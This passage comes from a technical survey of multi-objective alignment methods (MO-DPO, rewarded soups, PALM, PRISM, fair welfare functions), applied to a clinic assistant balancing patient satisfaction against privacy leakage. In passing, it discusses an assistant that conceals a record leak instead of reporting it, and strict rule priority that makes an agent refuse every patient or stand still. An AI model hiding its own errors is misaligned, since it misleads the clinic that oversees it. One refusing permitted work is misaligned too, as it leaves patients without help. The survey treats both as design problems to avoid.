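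The strongest objection is that an agent may ignore its main goal and every lower rule just to slightly reduce an unavoidable risk to the top rule, as Neufeld and colleagues warn. The motionless Pac-Man did much the same. Suppose writing any letter carries a one-in-a-million chance of a leak, and refusing to write carries none. Under strict priority without a tolerance, the assistant must refuse every patient.

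Defenders can reply that the rule should cover what the assistant does, not everything that might follow. The assistant can always obey "Never send records to an unapproved recipient", but nobody can promise that no leak will ever happen. How builders enforce the rule also matters. The filtered Pac-Man checked only its next move, so it had no reason to stand still, and it won 91.1% of its games in the larger maze.

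A tolerance also prevents the paralysis, but it can make choices inconsistent. For example, three letters might have leakage scores of 0, 0.15 and 0.30 and satisfaction scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, respectively. If the assistant accepts any letter within 0.20 of the lowest available leakage and then picks the most satisfying, it chooses the middle letter. If the letter with no leakage becomes unavailable, the assistant switches to the one that leaks 0.30, even though the middle one is still available. A fixed leakage limit of 0.20 avoids this inconsistency, but then a tiny difference in leakage around the limit outweighs any difference in satisfaction.

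Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler prefer to loosen the order itself. One norm still generally outranks another, but a large improvement on the lower norm can justify a very small loss on the higher one. They report better overall performance in Pac-Man. The top duty is no longer absolute, though overriding it can require a very large gain on a lower one. When the risk is as small as one in a million, allowing this trade-off seems more reasonable than refusing to help anyone.

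Duties can also conflict. If a patient collapses while using the assistant, protecting their address conflicts with sending an ambulance. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective, ranks the norms, and calculates penalties that enforce the ranking. In an example from AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an agent must avoid dangerous areas, but reaching a market by a deadline has priority. The agent crosses one dangerous area because there is no other way out. Later it takes a safe path, although crossing another dangerous area would have earned more reward. The lower duty still applies when the higher one doesn't require breaking it.

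A fixed ranking can still be too crude, because the situation often determines which duty matters more. Privacy should outrank speed when a patient is disputing a bill, but not when they have stopped breathing. Exceptions handle this better than moving privacy down the list for every patient. Neufeld's logic can express such exceptions, such as allowing a parent to break the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital.

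Some duties arise only after a breach. If the assistant has sent a record to the wrong person, it should tell the clinic. Neufeld's 2022 method can give the same penalty whether or not the agent makes amends, so an assistant trained with it might have no reason to report the leak. The ranked method gives each duty its own penalty, so an assistant that leaks a record and hides the leak receives a larger penalty than one that leaks a record and reports it.

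## Training for many trade-offs and choosing afterwards

Builders have to settle a strict ranking, a weight or a limit before training starts. Alternatively, they can train for a range of trade-offs and let the clinic's managers pick one afterwards. The method determines whether option B is among the choices the managers see.

### One model for each setting

The simplest method is to choose several sets of weights, train a model with each, and keep all the models. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that using N sets requires N training runs and N copies of the model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in preferences can require a very different model, so the sets of weights have to be close together.

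Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each run cheaper. They extended direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. DPO treats the model as if training had already maximised some reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model. The reward of a response is then

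β · log(model's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The model therefore implies a score for every response.

In multi-objective DPO, this implied score should equal w₁·satisfaction + w₂·privacy. Suppose the builders have pairs of letters in which patients marked the more satisfying one, plus a separate privacy score for each letter. The difference in satisfaction between two letters is then

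(difference in implied score − w₂ · difference in privacy) ÷ w₁

and training adjusts the model until these differences predict the patients' choices. Say one letter is 1 point better on satisfaction and 3 points worse on privacy, and both weights are 0.5. Its implied score has to end up 1 point below the other letter's (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3), so the model learns to favour the more private letter even though patients preferred the other.

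Zhou and colleagues report that this method matched or beat existing ones with about a third of the computation that reinforcement learning needed. But each setting still needs its own training run, and in theory the resulting policy is the same one a weighted sum would give.

### Merging models

Rame and colleagues need only one run per term. They start from one pretrained model, train a separate copy on each term, and then average the copies' parameters:

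merged parameters = λ·(parameters trained on satisfaction) + (1 − λ)·(parameters trained on privacy)

Anyone can then change λ without more training. This works only if the copies stay close together, which is likely when they start from the same pretrained model. It generally fails for networks trained from scratch.

On two summarisation tasks, the merged models formed about as good a front as models trained separately at many weights. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and separate training scored 1.186.

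The working hypothesis is that a merged model does at least as well on every term as the corresponding weighted average of the separate models' scores. At the clinic, training on satisfaction alone gives C and training on privacy alone gives A. For the hypothesis to hold at λ = 0.4, the merged model would need an average satisfaction of at least 0.72 and an average leakage of at most 0.20. B's satisfaction is only 0.70, so merging that works as intended would not produce B. The model would have to use A for 60% of patients and C for the rest.

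Merging is also imprecise. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared it with training directly at the target weight and with picking a nearby model already trained. Merging was the closer of the two shortcuts to direct training on average, but its reward fell well short at a weight of 0.9, and neither shortcut reliably reproduced the directly trained model. These results come from one training run per weight.

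*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) searches for good mixing proportions instead of assuming that evenly spaced ones are good enough, and keeps a set of merged models with different strengths. *Merge and Guide* (2025) explains that merging often works well for combining separate skills, but that one merged model may not be enough when aims conflict directly. For example, a complete answer is likely to include something irrelevant.

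### One model with adjustable settings

A weight-conditioned model takes the weights as input, along with the situation. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The trainer draws new weights at random for each episode, gives them to the model, and uses them to combine the scores for the update. One model can then learn the behaviour that many settings share, instead of separate models each learning it again. But it may blur the differences between settings, as the shared policy of Ultes and colleagues did for Cambridge restaurants.

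Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, gave the model target scores instead of weights. They scored every response in a dataset on each term, wrote those scores into the prompt, and trained the model to reproduce the response. A user can then ask for particular scores. In a further stage, the model writes new responses to ambitious targets, and a filter removes any response that falls below a threshold on every term. Yang and colleagues report a better Pareto front than rewarded soups or weighted-sum reinforcement learning, using about 10% of the latter's computing time.

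To get B, a manager could ask for a satisfaction of 0.70 and a leakage of 0.20. The model can comply only if it was trained on letters like B, and the filter may remove them. With privacy scored as 1 − leakage, thresholds of 0.75 for satisfaction and 0.85 for privacy would keep A and C but discard B, which is fairly good on both terms but meets neither threshold.

Yang and colleagues also convert weights into targets. With two terms, a term weighted at least 0.5 gets its highest score in the data as its target, and a term weighted lower gets a target partway up its range. With weights of 0.7 for satisfaction and 0.3 for privacy, the clinic would ask for a satisfaction of 0.90 and a leakage of 0.20. None of the three letters achieves both, so it's hard to predict what the model would write.

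*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarisation. The paper proves that, for small problems and under mild conditions, each setting has exactly one best set of average scores, which changes gradually with the setting. This would remove the clinic's sudden jump from C to A. But the rule applies to averages, so moderate settings would give mixtures of A and C, not B.

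### How few policies are enough?

Even when changing the weights is free, somebody has to test the resulting behaviour. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* introduces PALM, an algorithm that looks for a small portfolio of policies containing a nearly optimal one for every set of weights. If J_w(π) is the weighted reward of policy π, minus any penalty for drift, then for every w the portfolio must contain a policy with

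J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε)·(best possible value at w) − δ

where ε and δ are the relative and absolute losses that the builders accept.

PALM starts with a grid of weights that is finer near zero, because rounding causes larger relative errors in small weights. A grid with even steps of 0.1 would round a weight of 0.05 to 0 or 0.1, an error of 100% either way. PALM then trains policies one at a time, only at weights where the existing policies might not be good enough. Finally, it removes redundant policies.

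The search saves training runs because the best possible value is a convex function of the weights. Between any two weights PALM has tried, the best possible value can't lie above the straight line joining the two known values.

Suppose the clinic gives satisfaction a weight of v and privacy (1 − leakage) a weight of 1 − v, and accepts a 10% loss. Training at v = 0 gives A, with a value of 1.00, and training at v = 1 gives C, with 0.90. The best value at v = 0.5 is therefore at most 0.95. A scores 0.80 at that weight, which could be as much as 16% below the best, so PALM trains there and gets A again. This means 0.80 is the best value at v = 0.5, and the straight lines now show that A or C is within 10% of the best at every other weight. PALM stops after three runs and keeps A and C.

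The paper guarantees a portfolio of at most

d · (2 + (6/μ)·ln(1/α))^(d−1)

policies for d terms, where μ and α set the tolerances. The relative loss is at most 2μ. The absolute loss is at most 3dα times the largest possible total reward, plus 2μ times the largest drift penalty. Any failure of training to find the best policy adds to these losses. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 557 policies for two terms and 86 million for four, so the formula is of little use for planning. In practice far fewer were enough:

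| Task | Terms | Weights in grid | Policies tried | Policies kept | Worst loss | Worst loss with evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.00% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

The losses are relative to policies optimised separately for 20 to 200 test weights. For the safety and assistant tasks, PALM obtained each policy by blending the word predictions of existing models, without training new ones.

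The comparison somewhat favors PALM, because the evenly spaced portfolios kept every policy they tried, while PALM tried two to four times as many. A fairer test gave an evenly spaced grid the same search and pruning as PALM. With five policies on the assistant task, the worst loss was 13.7% for evenly spaced weights alone, 4.1% with the search and pruning added, and 0.02% for PALM.

Evenly spaced weights can also waste effort. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the models gave almost identical answers at weights of (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), both saying that it isn't. At PALM's choice of roughly (0.70, 0.30), the answer was that it is generally wrong.

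PALM never includes B, because it selects only from policies that are best at some weight. This matters most when the clinic can deploy just one policy. The worst relative loss over all weights would be 33% for A, 50% for C and 22% for B, so PALM would return A even though B is the best single policy by PALM's measure.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that merging rewards before each update makes the aims compete and leaves the model worse at all of them. Its method, PRISM, trains a "positive" policy for each reward term and one shared "negative" policy that learns to produce failures of any kind. All the policies use the same language model, and a short learned prefix selects the policy.

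To write each token, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

combined logit = α₁·(satisfaction policy) + α₂·(privacy policy) − γ·(negative policy)

The coefficients satisfy α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1, and users can change them without retraining. During training, the combined policy generates the responses, and each positive policy learns from its own term's advantages. Updates to the negative policy change only its prefix, so the shared model doesn't learn to fail. Running the policies in parallel keeps the delay per token short, but memory and computation grow with the number of terms.

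Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO, which normalises each term before adding them, on two sets of science questions. The rewards were for correct answers and the right format:

| Model | Test | Accuracy, GDPO | Accuracy, PRISM | Right format, GDPO | Right format, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | ScienceQA | 67.94% | 69.91% | 80.37% | 95.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GPQA | 28.35% | 33.04% | 26.34% | 81.25% |
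| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ScienceQA | 76.64% | 76.72% | 99.93% | 99.53% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPQA | 29.01% | 29.24% | 76.56% | 87.95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ScienceQA | 82.80% | 84.11% | 99.81% | 98.97% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GPQA | 29.91% | 31.92% | 85.94% | 88.17% |

PRISM was more accurate in all six comparisons, but its largest gains were in format. On the overall score, which combines accuracy, format and the share of answers that get both right, PRISM led GDPO by 17.8 points on the DeepSeek model and 1.3 on the larger Qwen model. The paper reports a lead of 8.0 points on the smaller Qwen model, but that figure depends on an arithmetic error. PRISM's GPQA average should be 47.62, not 58.45, which reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

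PRISM and GDPO scored about the same on tool use. PRISM scored 53.46% on the benchmark's own accuracy measure and GDPO scored 52.13%, but GDPO was slightly ahead on a stricter measure, with 36.38% to PRISM's 36.20%. PRISM scored 0.03 to 0.22 points higher for both usefulness and harmlessness on three sets of conversations. Removing the negative policy lowered the stricter tool-use score to 34.75%, so the negative policy seems to help.

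The title overstates the difference from a weighted sum. With a drift penalty, the formula for the best policy has the score in its exponent. Multiplying policies for several terms adds their scores, so the result is the best policy for the weighted sum. The negative policy subtracts a penalty that is large when any term is low, and this penalty is the only part of PRISM's objective that isn't a weighted sum. PRISM's advantage over GDPO therefore probably comes mostly from how it learns.

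A strong enough penalty could give B the highest score. Suppose the penalty equals an option's largest shortfall from the ideal, as in Chebyshev scalarisation. At γ = 0.05, the value in PRISM's tests of adjustable weights, B never has the highest score. At γ = 0.1, it does only when α₁ is between 0.70 and 0.72.

### What the managers get to see

Roijers and colleagues use the term convex coverage set for a set that contains a best policy for every weighted sum. For the clinic, this set is A and C. It leaves out B, which is on the Pareto front if the assistant has to choose one option for everyone. The methods differ in whether they can offer B for every patient:

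| Method | What builders train | Can it offer B? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weighted sums or multi-objective DPO | One model per setting | No |
| Weight-conditioned model using a weighted sum | One model | No |
| Rewarded soups | One model per term | Not if merging works as intended |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model | Yes, if its training data include such letters |
| PALM | A small portfolio | No |
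| PRISM | One model with several prefixes | Only if the shared penalty is strong enough |

To show managers all three options, builders can vary a limit instead of a weight. Training with a maximum leakage per patient of 0, then 0.20, then 0.50 would give A, B and C.

The usual ways of comparing fronts may not show that B is missing. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) reports hypervolume and expected utility, the average score of the best available policy over randomly drawn preferences. If those preferences are weighted sums, adding B to A and C leaves expected utility unchanged, because B never has the highest score. Hypervolume rises only from 0.75 to 0.78. Both measures also depend on accurate scores. *One Model for All* (2026), which trains a controllable language model, acknowledges that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than the reward models it uses.

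Even with a better front, someone has to choose a point on it. If a new training method raised satisfaction by 0.05 for all three options, every manager should welcome it, but they would still disagree about how much leakage to accept.

### Who should choose?

Rame and colleagues, like Hayes and colleagues, object to leaving the trade-off to engineers. They argue that choosing it after training is more transparent and fairer. This is convincing when the person choosing bears the consequences. A patient, for example, can reasonably set the weights to get shorter letters, or to wait longer for a cheaper answer.

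Privacy is different because the letter may contain facts about other people. A patient can usually agree to share their own diagnosis, but if the letter also mentions a sister's genetic test, a patient who lowers the privacy setting gives up some of the sister's privacy to get a better letter. The clinic also has legal duties to protect its records, which a user can't cancel by changing the setting.

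One response is to restrict the range of weights that users can set. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* shows that builders can run PALM on only part of the weight space, which could exclude settings that nobody should use. The restriction has to apply to the ratio between weights, because a user who can raise the satisfaction weight without limit can make any minimum privacy weight irrelevant. The restriction is also coarse in the clinic example, because users who can set w only above 0.6 always get A, but those who can go even slightly lower can get C.

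It seems better to restrict outcomes. The clinic can measure every policy's leakage and remove any policy above 0.20 before anyone chooses. If the menu contains A, B and C, users can still choose between A and B. A menu made with a weighted sum lacks B, so only A is left and neither managers nor users have a choice.

A small menu of policies makes this practical because the clinic can test each one thoroughly. A continuous range of settings has too many to test, and testing a merged model at two settings doesn't establish that those in between are safe. The clinic also has to control the mixing, because anyone who can set PRISM's coefficients freely can set the one for privacy to zero.

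A different approach treats each affected person's interest as a separate term and combines the terms with a fairness rule. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts the parties' scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

welfare = ω₁·(lowest score) + ω₂·(next lowest) + …, with ω₁ > ω₂ > …

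The rule never ranks an outcome above one that dominates it. Swapping scores between parties doesn't change the overall score, and a transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one raises it, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. Users can still set the weights, including how much extra the worst-off party counts. But each weight applies to a rank rather than a person, so users can't choose to ignore the sister.

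Suppose the patient's score is satisfaction, the sister's is 1 − leakage, and the weights are 0.8 for whichever party is worse off and 0.2 for the other. Welfare is 0.68 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.58 for C. B has the highest welfare whenever the worse-off party's weight is above two thirds.

Siddique and colleagues state that fair policies stay within the convex coverage set. This is true only if mixtures of policies count, since neither A nor C alone matches B here. Using A and C equally often would give each party an average of 0.75, and a welfare of 0.75. But each patient has a different sister, and half of the sisters would still have their information leaked, so the rule should apply to individuals rather than to averages.

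The same paper shows why past treatment matters. Suppose one party has already received 10 and the other nothing, and the next action can give them either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If only the next action counts, (5, 5) is fairer, with a welfare of 5 rather than 2. If what they already have also counts, the totals are (10, 10) or (15, 5), so giving (0, 10) is fairer, with a welfare of 10 rather than 7. An assistant that applied this to privacy would protect someone more carefully after earlier leaks.

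Siddique and colleagues built three learning algorithms on these ideas. One applies the welfare function at each step, another also tracks past rewards, and the third adds random choice. In simulations of wildlife conservation, resource gathering and online advertising, they all achieved higher welfare than three existing methods, partly because the existing methods weren't trained to maximise it. In the conservation task, the older Envelope method failed to balance the sea otter and abalone populations under preferences it hadn't seen in training, while the new methods kept them more even. None of the experiments involved language models or privacy.

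The rule depends heavily on how the clinic compares different people's scores. If the clinic treats leaks as twice as harmful, scoring the sister's privacy as 1 − 2·leakage, B's welfare falls to 0.62 and the rule selects A. Someone has to decide how a leaked genetic test compares with an unsatisfying letter, and the sister, who has the most to lose, is unlikely to be asked. The rule also gives no special status to legal duties, so the clinic would have to remove unlawful options before applying it.
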